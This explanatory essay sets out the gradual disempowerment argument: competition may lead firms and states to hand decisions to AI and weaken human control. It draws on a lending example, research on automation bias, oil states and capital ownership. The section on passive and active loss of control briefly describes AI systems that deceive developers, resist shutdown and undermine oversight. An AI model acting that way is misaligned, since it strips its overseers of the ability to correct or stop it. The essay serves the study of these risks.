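# Loss of human control over the economy and politics through competition, even when it is foreseen

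## What human control is, and two ways of losing it

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human control over the economy and politics as AI systems replace people, without any AI seizing power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). One proposed cause is competition. Firms and states that hand decisions to AI may get ahead of those that keep people in charge, so each has a reason to do it, even if all of them foresee the loss of control. This raises a dispute about remedies, because a firm can understand its AI well and still let it make the decisions.

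Suppose a lender makes loans to small businesses. An AI model scores each application, and a loan officer reads the file before any money goes out. The officers notice, for example, that a bakery's one bad year came from a burst pipe, or that two applicants have submitted the same invoice. Then a rival stops using officers. It answers applicants in minutes, charges a little less and starts to take the good customers. When the lender's staff meet to discuss this, nobody thinks that dropping review is good for lending. Several people point out that if every lender does it, the whole sector will repeat the same mistakes with no one in a position to notice. They drop review anyway, because if they kept it, they would lose the business to the rival and the loans would still go out unreviewed.

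This worry deserves to be taken seriously. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit together. In the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, officials expected the risks to grow, potentially rapidly, as firms deploy more advanced AI.

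Much of the automation in the story already exists. For most of the history of consumer credit, a person made the loan decision, but lenders are now moving away from that, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Upstart (2025), a US AI lending marketplace that serves more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of the 428,056 loans on its platform in the third quarter of 2025 required no human involvement by the company, from the first rate request to the final funding (for car loans, to the signing of the agreement). The share was also 91% a year earlier, but of 188,149 loans, so the number that went through without anyone at Upstart more than doubled, from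 about 171,000 to about 390,000.

There is less evidence that competition is driving this automation. Upstart's figures don't show whether rivals pushed it into automating, or whether automation made its loans worse (the company advertises that lenders can "approve more borrowers at lower rates"). BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* describes a race among banks to adopt agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions by itself. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a suggestion that firms are spending fast because they expect an advantage from being first. But some members of the Consortium, a forum for banks, technology companies and academics, doubted that being first matters as much in finance as in technology, and thought that access to good data matters more.

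### Explicit and implicit control

Human control is people's practical ability, not just their formal authority, to change what an economic or political system does. Consortium members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off an AI system but also impedes payments across the financial system. Somebody has the authority to press the switch but might well not dare to use it.

Explicit control is the part of human control that people exercise on purpose. For example, workers strike, customers boycott a company whose conduct they dislike, voters vote out a government, and regulators ban a product.

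Implicit control is the influence people have because firms and states need their work, taxes, service and consent. It is harder to see, since nobody has to do anything to exercise it. A lender that needs forty loan officers cannot long maintain a policy that all forty refuse to carry out. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people educated and employed, and one that relies on human soldiers and clerks must consider that they might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues, who drew the distinction, think implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

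The explicit kind also depends on the implicit kind. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers' work. After the lender replaces its forty officers, they still have the legal right to strike, but a strike would have little effect.

People can control lending without reviewing every loan. If Upstart's managers can see what their model is doing, change it and make the change last, then people still control lending there, although nobody at the company reads most of the files. We can't tell from the 91% figure whether the managers can do this. Human control also doesn't guarantee good results. Loan officers with complete control have turned people down for terrible reasons, and a model may well do better. But if the model does worse, people who have lost control of it can't correct it.

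### Why a signature is not control

Suppose the lender becomes uneasy about its decision and brings back one officer to approve the model's recommendations. The officer has to clear 240 files in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. Each file consists of a score and a summary, both produced by the model. The officer has to write a justification to refuse a loan the model favours, but can approve it with a click. Formally, a human now decides every loan. This is nominal oversight, in which a person signs off on decisions but does not in practice change them.

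An experiment gives some reason to expect the clicking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-initiated review of research, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they already had a favourable view of AI. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Annotation is very different from lending, and a loan officer who has to answer for defaults might check more carefully, since the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

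Bengio and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. This is only one study, in medicine, but if the same happens to loan officers, one who has spent a year clicking may no longer be able to spot the burst pipe, even with time to check and full authority to refuse. The AI's summary won't help much, because it may be wrong without looking wrong. *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), a report by the IFoA, Britain's professional body for actuaries, warns that AI outputs can be "useful, confident, and wrong at the same time".

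Some bankers foresee this problem. The Consortium's members include staff of HSBC, Santander and Goldman Sachs, who speak for themselves and not for their employers. Members noted that keeping a "human in the loop" (a person who checks or approves what an AI does) may become a strain as firms adopt AI agents and move them from the back office into dealings with the market. One member thought errors could become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's components in real time, not just its outputs.

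We can test oversight by looking at cases where the model is wrong. If the officer changes the decision in those cases, the officer has some control. A low rate of refusals doesn't prove that oversight is nominal, since there is little to refuse when the model is good.

### Ignorance and incentives

A lender might drop human review because its managers wrongly believe that the model catches everything the officers used to catch. If they saw the losses, they would bring the officers back, whatever the rival was doing. This is an information problem, meaning a harmful choice that the actor would drop if fully informed, even if no one else changed their conduct.

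The lender at the meeting is in a different position. Its staff already have the facts, and more facts would not change their decision, because the rival would still be taking their customers and other people would still bear much of the harm. This is an incentive problem, meaning that a fully informed actor would still make the harmful choice, given what the others do.

Financial regulators are familiar with both problems. The Bank of England committee wrote that the collective behaviour of firms can threaten stability when firms lack "sufficient information or incentives" to take account of what happens to the whole system. Ignorance is a real concern in this sector, since around half of the firms that answered the Bank's 2024 survey on AI reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they use. A real lender probably has some of each problem. Separating them requires comparing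 what the lender gains from dropping review with the resulting harm that it bears itself, not just asking its managers what they knew.

Telling the two problems apart matters because a remedy for one can do nothing for the other. Audits, training, disclosure and clearer explanations reduce ignorance. With all of them, the lender at the meeting would still drop review, though it would understand more exactly what it was doing. That lender needs something that changes its rival's conduct or the reward for dropping review, such as a rule that binds every lender, liability for the damage, or an agreement under which each lender can check that the others are complying. Conversely, a law that forces review on lenders who would have restored it after one good audit uses money and political effort for little benefit, and the review it produces may be no better than that of the officer with 240 files.

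Some real proposals are hard to classify. BusinessWorld reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee wants regulators to run AI-specific stress tests, and wants guidance on how far senior managers should be expected to understand the systems they oversee. The stress tests would mostly supply information. The guidance could either supply information or change incentives. It would address ignorance if it only told managers what to learn, but if managers could lose their careers over a system they did not understand, they would have a reason to slow down even when a rival doesn't.

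### Passive and active loss of control

The lender's model does what its developers built it to do, and it does not seek power or resist anyone's control. Much of the writing on AI risk is about a different possibility, in which a system with goals its developers never intended deceives them, resists shutdown and can no longer be controlled.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish "active" from "passive" loss of control. They define loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their section on loss of control covers only the active kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. In a footnote, they describe passive loss as occurring when the broad adoption of AI "undermines human control through over-reliance on AI" for decision-making or other important functions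 of society, and they refer readers to a partial discussion under the heading of human autonomy.

The lender's case is passive in this sense, but "over-reliance" doesn't describe it well. People over-rely on a machine when they trust it more than they should. The staff at the meeting trust the model about as much as they should, and still hand over the decision. The discussion of autonomy is largely about individual users, and covers automation bias, fading skills and emotional dependence on chatbots. Competition comes up in the section on active loss, which says that economic incentives, strategic pressures and the hope of a lasting advantage shape decisions to deploy AI, and that deployers may feel pressure to spend less on safeguards. So the 2026 edition covers the parts of the lender's problem separately, and a reader who looks up "loss of control" will mostly find material on active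 loss.

Whether a loss of control is passive or active depends on what the AI does, and people can allow either kind through ignorance or because of incentives. A company that cuts safety testing to beat a rival to market could cause an active loss of control purely because of incentives. People might even do it on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems among the routes to loss of control. Passive loss could also make active loss easier, since a sector that has laid off its reviewers has fewer people who would notice a model misbehaving.

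### Interpretability

Interpretability is a set of methods for understanding what an AI model does and why. It is needed because a large modern model learns to judge loan applications through training, which adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers until the outputs are good, rather than from rules that someone wrote down. An engineer who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the bakery was refused. Some researchers therefore look inside the model for the parts that produce a given output. Others try to have a cooperative model teach its user how it works, which is called agentic interpretability. A user may want an explanation of a single decision (the bakery) or of the system's general behaviour (it marks down every seasonal business), and Consortium members stressed that these are different things to explain. Either explanation could solve an information problem. The lender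 at the meeting already knows enough, so interpretability would have to help that lender less directly, perhaps by making human review cheaper or by letting rivals check on one another.

### Questions for judging a case

Someone who has to judge whether competition is costing people control, in lending or anywhere else, needs answers to these questions:

1. How exactly would competition push people out? Who gains by removing a person from the decision, and what happens to those who refuse?
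2. How much control, explicit and implicit, do people still have, and what would measure it?
3. Would the actor stop if it knew everything relevant and its rivals carried on as before?
4. What have the companies or governments done since they saw the risk?
5. What does it cost, in time, money and performance, to keep a person in the decision?
6. What could a better explanation of the AI system change, and for whom?
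7. Is competition making the systems themselves harder to understand?
8. Could well-informed rivals agree to hold back, and could each of them verify that the others had?
9. Which measures would change what an actor gains by dropping human review?
10. How much of the case rests on evidence, and how much on argument alone?

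## How competition could push people out of economic and political decisions

One lender that drops its loan officers takes very little control away from anybody. Customers can go elsewhere, and a regulator can order the officers back. Kulveit and colleagues claim something much larger: the same pressure acts on nearly every firm, and on governments too, and it could leave people unable to change what either of them does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, brought the argument to ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It has six steps:

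1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly produce what people want at the moment, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so because people have both explicit control (deliberate steering) and implicit control (being needed).
3. If they come to need people less, both sources of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
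5. Trouble spreads between systems. A company can turn money into political influence, for example, and political influence into more money.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may even struggle to stay alive.

The doubtful step in the argument is from "firms and states need people less" to "people have less control". Few people would dispute that governments need human work today, or that money buys influence. But a retired judge does no work that anyone depends on, and she can still vote, own shares and write to a newspaper. The argument has to explain why these would stop giving people influence.

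### Why firms would replace people

In the US, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for work has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century. So the people who make things are mostly the people who buy them. A bakery, for example, can get a loan because its customers earn wages and want to buy bread.

Earlier machines did not change this arrangement. The calculator took over arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI may be different because it could take over that judgement as well, leaving displaced workers without more complicated jobs to move into. The argument depends on this assumption about what AI will be able to do. If some valuable work stays with people, those who do it keep some bargaining power, though others may not.

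If the assumption holds, competition does much to push people out of decisions, as it did at the lender. Clarke and Whittlestone make the general point in a footnote to *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022). Without a great deal of cooperation, anyone who doesn't spend part of their resources on staying competitive, instead of on what they value, loses out to those who do. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection also works on the AI systems themselves. He thinks evolutionary pressure tends to favour selfish species, and that this is probably true of future AIs too.

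Lenders that use AI can pull ahead of those that rely on loan officers faster because models can be copied cheaply. A loan officer needs years to learn the work, and a lender can't duplicate her. But it can run a thousand more copies of a model for the price of the computing, at any hour and in any country, and retrain them all at once. Even if two lenders judged loan applications equally well, an investor would still prefer the one that could double in size within a month.

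Regulation gives the lender another reason to replace the officer with AI. When the lender employs an officer, it has to obey rules on minimum pay and safety and pay social security contributions, and the officer pays income tax. These costs disappear when the officer leaves. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that AI systems operate in a "regulatory vacuum" by comparison, but that is too strong for lending, where regulators supervise the lender whatever tools it uses.

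People may also stop learning the work before machines can do it. If students expect a model to judge loans in five years, few of them will train as loan officers, and the lender won't pay to train them either. The lender then has to automate, partly because there are few people left to hire. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It makes cases awkward to judge, because a forecast of automation can help bring it about even if the technology turns out worse than expected.

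Some automation isn't driven by competition. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes institutions that regard replacing labour with technology as modern in itself, so anyone who resists looks sentimental or economically naive. A manager who automates for this reason would do so even without competitors, so a rule that restrained her competitors wouldn't stop her.

Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong the competitive pressure is. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on their paper, the researcher Tom Davidson complains that the discussion is too abstract to weigh this pressure against people's selfish reasons for not losing control. His criticism seems fair. Firms face pressure to automate with almost any technology, and we can't tell from that alone whether the pressure is strong enough to overcome a law or a worried board.

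The speed is also uncertain. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI displaces people gradually while firms employ humans and machines side by side. But if firms have already sorted themselves into human-only and machine-only ones, a further improvement in AI can wipe out the human-only firms all at once, so a slow rise in unemployment may come before a sudden spike. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If either model is right, good wages and slow job losses are poor evidence that nothing is wrong. But they aren't evidence that something is wrong either, so both models are hard to test before the sudden decline they predict.

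### An economy that doesn't need customers

There is an obvious objection to all this. Firms need someone to sell to, and people without wages can't buy much.

Automated companies could operate without human customers by selling to each other. Scott Alexander's essay "Ascended Economy" (2016) discussed groups of automated corporations that form self-sufficient sectors, as when one company mines metal for robots and another builds the robots that do the mining. In 2021, Andrew Critch described how competition could lead to this in a scenario called the "production web", which he and Stuart Russell developed further in 2023. Companies automate their internal work because it makes them faster, then come to prefer dealing with other automated companies because those deals also close faster. Eventually the automated companies supply one another with everything they need, and neither production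 nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being. People in the scenario see the pattern but never agree on when to slow it down or by how much.

The lender's best customers would then be an automated warehouse and the automated haulier that serves it, because both send complete accounts within a second. The baker, who sends photographs of receipts and phones every week, would take more work to serve. The lender could therefore end up lending less to bakers even if nobody there disliked them.

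Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) had already described a slower way for results to drift from what people want. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. The lender can easily measure repayments, but not whether a town still has a bakery. A model that gets better every year at increasing repayments may take the business steadily further from goals that are harder to measure.

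The production web scenario leaves open who owns these companies. If human shareholders receive the profits, they can spend them on bread, so the web does have human customers. The biggest disagreement about the argument is probably whether ownership would keep people in charge.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or grow much richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. They might live on dividends or a state income while most of the economy builds computing infrastructure for purposes that nobody chose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop maintaining people's food supply chains because other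 customers pay more.

Relative disempowerment requires far less to go wrong than absolute disempowerment does. It requires AI to take over most economic decisions and people to be unable to take them back. Absolute disempowerment also requires redistribution, property rights and charity to fail over a long period, in a world with a great deal to redistribute. A critic who shows that people would still have enough to eat has therefore answered only the claim about absolute disempowerment.

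A relative loss of human economic power is much harder to see than an absolute one, because GDP would grow and household incomes might too. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.

### Why governments would need people less

A government that depends on its people has reasons to treat them tolerably well, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues look at three ways governments depend on their people.

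A state depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and military service. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence was a key reason why states became more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. If AI companies came to produce most of the state's revenue, it would have less reason to invest in people.

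A government also needs soldiers and police. It can't do too much harm to their families, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. A government that relied on autonomous weapons instead would have less reason to fear this, and AI surveillance might let it find and stop protests before they form.

A state also needs officials to apply the law. Even when the text of a law is rigid, a clerk or judge decides how to handle unusual cases, and sometimes quietly declines to do something cruel. An AI system could apply the same law more consistently and without taking bribes, which would be a great improvement in many countries, but it would also remove the person who might have objected. If AI systems also start to draft laws, the laws may become too complicated for citizens to understand without the help of AI.

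Competition between states, like competition between firms, could push people out of decisions. A country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may lose ground to one that doesn't. Morgan MacInnes and colleagues make a wider argument in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, competition strongly affects how far states support human flourishing, and a seemingly beneficial technology can make people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive. Under such conditions, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* adds that in domestic politics, once politicians treat AI as a matter of national power, their opponents can portray a pause to protect human skills as weakness.

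Even a ruler with no foreign rival would like officials who never object or build a following of their own. Some of the danger to political control comes from this wish rather than from competition, and a treaty between rival states would not reduce that part of the danger.

One objection is that citizens of a democracy can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of AI-run company, considers the worry that such companies would accumulate resources and speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers partly with taxation and redistribution, and partly by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People would have these powers in law, and probably in practice for some time. But a vote works because officials carry out the result, courts enforce it, and the losers expect resistance if they ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues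 worry about what happens when people are no longer there to carry out the result, enforce it or resist. They don't establish that elections would fail in these conditions, and no country has ever held one in them.

### Evidence from states that live on oil

A rentier state lives largely on income from outside, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its people. Political scientists have studied such states for decades. In theory, citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate the possible effects of AI revenue, and these states are perhaps the closest thing to a historical test of their argument.

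Interest in the question grew after *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which asked whether oil makes countries less democratic after accounting for other factors, whether this holds beyond the Middle East and for other minerals, and what might cause it. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) counted hundreds of studies since then. An earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. It also linked petroleum to the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

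Other researchers think much of this is a statistical mistake. Suppose a country had weak courts and an overly powerful army long before oil was found there. Researchers who compare it with Denmark will wrongly attribute its lack of democracy to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself as its dependence on oil and minerals changed. They found no link between that dependence and weaker democracy or less complete transitions to democracy. In the version published in 2011, they argued that the usual cross-country studies cover too few years, and that the link found in those studies may come from lasting differences between countries that the studies can't observe. Their data run from 1800 to 2006, according to a reply by Andersen and Ross.

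Causation may also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that countries with abundant resources tend to have better institutions and faster growth. In their view, conflict and bad institutions make a country dependent on its resources, presumably because other industries stay away.

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Oil might lower a country's score on a scale of democracy without changing whether it counts as a democracy, or the reverse. There is also much better evidence that oil keeps dictators in office than that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it found oil and still is one. The oil studies therefore offer only modest support for worries about AI in established democracies.

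The comparison with oil states may understate the danger. An oil state still needs soldiers, police and clerks, usually many of them. AI could reduce a state's need for all of these as well as for taxpayers, so the states that Kulveit and colleagues describe would depend less on people than any oil state has.

But the comparison with oil states may also overstate the risk, because a state with a highly automated economy might not receive the money that automation generates. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a simulation of the UK, ordinary corporation tax captures almost none of the lasting profit from AI, because firms pay that profit out as a licence fee and deduct the fee from their taxable income. A tax on robots misses the profit too, and only a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the money as it leaves the country captures it.

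*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) contains a similar warning for the EU. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, but it also moves income from labour to capital, which governments tax more lightly, and the deficit grows if public services expand with demand. Automating more of the public sector adds to the fiscal pressure in all but two of the 27 member states. The model leaves out job losses, which would probably make things worse. These are only models, and a government could change its taxes. Still, they suggest a stage in which AI makes the state poorer without making it less dependent on its citizens. A government in that position might then tax AI companies heavily and come to depend on a handful of firms for its revenue. That would be closer to the oil case, except that AI companies, unlike oil fields, can lobby the government.

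### How a remedy can move the problem elsewhere

Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a generous income. This would replace people's lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also weaken them politically, because they would depend on the government for income and it would no longer depend on them for taxes. A former loan officer who wanted to protest could no longer withhold tax on her wages, and the government could stop her payments.

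They see the same difficulty with other remedies. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and hear. If voters get more direct control over the state to stop it from abusing that power, whoever or whatever shapes their opinions gains more influence over the state.

Kulveit has since described meeting this often in conversation. When he says that automation may destroy people's economic power, people answer that the state will redistribute. When he says the state may stop caring, they answer that democratic values will prevent it, and when he raises doubts about culture, somebody suggests an economic solution. He calls these "shell games", a phrase he takes from the writer TsviBT, because the hard part is always left to a system other than the one under discussion. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but they all fail if the economy,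 the state and culture are losing their need for people at the same time.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single safeguard without examining it, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards fail. Some remedies depend less on the state than others. Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum of money from AI taxes, requiring them by law to invest it and letting them spend only the returns, so that the government wouldn't have to vote for redistribution every year. The state would still have to protect the investments, as Kulveit would point out, but it already does that for pensions.

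Davidson also asks why the links between systems should make things worse. He notes that economies, governments and cultures start out fairly good for people, so they could just as well keep each other that way. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the links could work in either direction. That seems right, so the links alone aren't enough to show that people will lose control. They can amplify a loss of control that has already begun somewhere, but to show that it will begin, the argument must show that people would lose their power in the economy.

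Another difficulty for the theory that people are treated decently because they are useful is that modern states support many people who do no paid work, including young children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities. One answer is that these people have relatives who work, and that workers expect to grow old themselves. Nobody would have working relatives in a fully automated economy, but people, including whoever was in charge, would presumably still love their relatives. Usefulness is surely part of why people have power, and may be the larger part, but the theory offers no good way to measure how much it matters.

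### Why noticing might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate to stop it. "Not necessarily", they answer, mainly because people might lack the power to stop it even if they noticed. People might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing them would spend some of the profit on lobbying and on changing public opinion, which would help them earn more and lobby more. The tobacco industry used these methods for decades to protect a product that was killing its customers.

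Culture matters here mainly because it can weaken resistance to handing decisions over to AI. People who rely on AI systems for news and company may hear fewer arguments against AI, or care less about the ones they hear. Advocates of handing decisions over can succeed without winning the argument if enough people think it old-fashioned to object.

Ignorance is also part of the problem, because growing prosperity can hide a relative loss of power. Better information would help people who don't notice the loss, but not people in the position of the lender's staff.

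Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this picture leaves out most of what societies do. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but hardly any that holds it back. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, strike, and sometimes turn against a technology because they feel it is forced on them. Their expectations alone can change events, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a sound bank. Jedlička expects major social conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI. He calls a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect powerful AI to arrive a "social singularity". He acknowledges that his historical examples are analogies, and they can't show that resistance would succeed. But they do make it hard to believe that everyone would watch a long decline without opposing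 it.

Timing probably matters more than either side allows. Few loan officers would strike while they still have the leverage to do so, because the harm from automation is small and mostly hypothetical at that stage. By the time the harm is plain, the leverage may be gone. Davidson, by contrast, thinks the slow pace means people can wait, because the problem will be easier to understand once it begins and they will have powerful AI to help with it. He may be right that it will be easier to understand, but people who wait until the loss of control is obvious may not have enough control left to reverse it.

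### Whether owning the capital is enough

Davidson's main economic objection is that although people may stop earning wages, somebody will still own the companies, the land and the computers. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition between them may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because anyone can copy them, and they would then have nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax those earnings at over 50% and give the revenue to people. He also sees no competitive reason for AIs to own anything, since a person can compete perfectly well by letting an AI make as much money as possible without oversight and keeping the profit.

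Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, starts from a group that was once in this position. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran most governments. Industry needed huge investment, and they had the money. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force at best, in many countries without any violence. Millidge gives five reasons to expect something similar with AI:

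- The valuable kind of capital changes. Land gave way to factories, and today's assets may give way to things that hardly exist yet.
- Nobody can invest in everything. Most growth happens in new firms, which ordinary investors can't easily buy into.
- Owners can't capture all the value that others create with their capital, since they don't know exactly what it is worth to each user. Some of it leaks away.
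- Leaks compound, and faster growth makes them compound sooner.
- Owners have little say over managers, who know far more about the business. Managers that think faster than their shareholders would have an even greater advantage.

If the original owners start with the whole economy and lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, their share after *n* rounds is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents in practice capture less than half of the new value. If the original owners kept half of their share each round, they would have about 3% of the economy after five rounds.

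This result depends on the leak running in only one direction. Suppose a tax returns some of the AIs' share to people in every round. If people lose a fraction *l* of their share and get back a fraction *t* of everyone else's, their share settles at *t*/(*l* + *t*). With a 1% leak and a 4% tax, people keep 80% of the economy indefinitely. With a 50% leak, they keep about 7%. So ownership alone probably doesn't preserve people's position, but ownership with a modest tax might, if the leaks are small. Their position would then depend on the state continuing to collect the tax, as Kulveit says in his reply to Davidson. Property rights also need a state to enforce them. Another respondent added that a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, unlike a worker who loses her savings and can earn more.

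The comparison with aristocrats is imperfect. In a comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the copy of Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that aristocrats were never a single class with a single interest. Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than now while their share of power shrank. He thinks the shift in power could take many decades or even centuries, and that people's political power would outlast their economic power. He also sees little direct profit in building AI agents that are fully independent of people, though he thinks economic pressure could slowly give AI agents more autonomy.

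Much of this disagreement comes from using "power" to mean both income and control. Davidson shows fairly convincingly that people could keep receiving the money. But his competitive investor, who lets an AI run everything and never checks on it, has already given up control in the sense that matters here. Although she owns the lender, she couldn't get the bakery its loan. Whether this is bad depends on how well the AI serves her, and therefore on alignment, which roughly means that an AI does what the people responsible for it want.

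### Power for a few people

Davidson expects most people to lose power. Only a small fraction of humanity owns much capital, and a state that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. But he doubts that the owners, executives and heads of government would lose power too. He guesses that all humans losing power even though the alignment problem has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

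There is some support for the claim about concentration. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses Thomas Piketty's finding that larger fortunes earn better returns. Between 1980 and 2010, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, since big funds can hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. If capital comes to earn nearly all income, such differences in returns will matter far more than they do today. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a static society with a permanent ruling caste as a possible end state, and notes that powerful people would have less incentive to care about everyone else. In that case, most people's slow loss of control and the concentration of power in a few would be the same process, at least for a while.

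Kulveit doubts that the few would stay in charge. He argues that the person at the top of a state or large company is often more its servant than its master, and that institutions will build AIs that serve the institution. His example is Britain's tax authority, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has lost both powers. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose power gradually. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power to avoid the same fate. The history does seem to fit a violent takeover followed by nervous concessions better than gradual disempowerment.

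A co-author of the paper suggested a more ordinary route, in which a leader might agree to let his AI do as it likes after a hundred years if he is rich and powerful until then. Each leader who takes such a bargain gains an immediate advantage, which puts pressure on the others to take one too. Davidson replies that the people at the top are few, will have truthful AI advisers if they want them, and should be able to coordinate.

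Whether a few hundred owners ran the world or nobody did would make little difference to most people, but it matters a good deal for choosing a remedy. If a few people are still in charge, they can decide to share power, and others can try to make them. Stopping a process that no one controls would require a different approach.

### Whether handing over decisions is bad at all

Davidson thinks the paper treats handing decisions to AI as a loss almost by definition. In Davidson's view, people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and a well-aligned AI could be better in all these respects, so refusing to hand decisions over to it might be a grave mistake.

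Kulveit replies that calling an AI "aligned" means little without saying whom or what it is aligned to. If a government's AIs are loyal to the state as an institution, its human leaders may end up as rubber stamps. If they are loyal to the president personally, a republic has become a dictatorship. Davidson finds this less worrying, because the leaders could see it coming and change the AIs' goals. Kulveit also raises a more practical problem. Even if researchers learn how to build well-aligned AI, it may perform worse or cost more than AI built with less care, and competition will then lead people to use misaligned systems instead. Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand over to misaligned AI, and he thinks this describes the danger better than the idea that the economy, culture and the state would disempower people together.

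The reader who defended the aristocrats' decline goes further and suggests that a peaceful transfer of power to AI agents would be less troubling if those agents deserve a say in the future, as our children do. Whether they deserve one is a moral question that competition doesn't settle. Competition would also be an odd way to choose successors, because it favors whoever undercuts their rivals.

People could also hand over a decision and keep the ability to take it back. For example, a lender whose model outperforms its loan officers could keep a few of them, with the authority to overrule the model and enough practice to know when they should. But a rival that employed no loan officers would have slightly lower costs.

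## Measuring how much control people still have

No official statistic measures how much control people have over an economy or a government, so anyone judging a case has to rely on indirect indicators. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they propose tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. Only labour's share has a long official record. Each indicator can also change independently of human control, so a stable reading doesn't show that people still have control.

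### Economic indicators

Labour's share of GDP is an imperfect measure of how much control people still have. In the US it has been stable at around 60%, so a large and lasting fall would be striking. But people can lose control without any fall. If a lender keeps all forty of its loan officers and makes each of them approve an AI model's recommendations at 240 files a day, the officers no longer decide anything, but labour's share doesn't move because their wages are the same as before. Labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as when landlords or monopolies take more of the income.

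AI's share of GDP would be more informative, but national accounts don't record it separately. When a lender pays an AI company for a model, statisticians record the fee as a cost to the lender and as revenue for the AI company, which divides it among suppliers, staff and owners. Statisticians therefore count the model's work as wages and profits. To separate it out, they would have to estimate how much of a loan's value came from the model.

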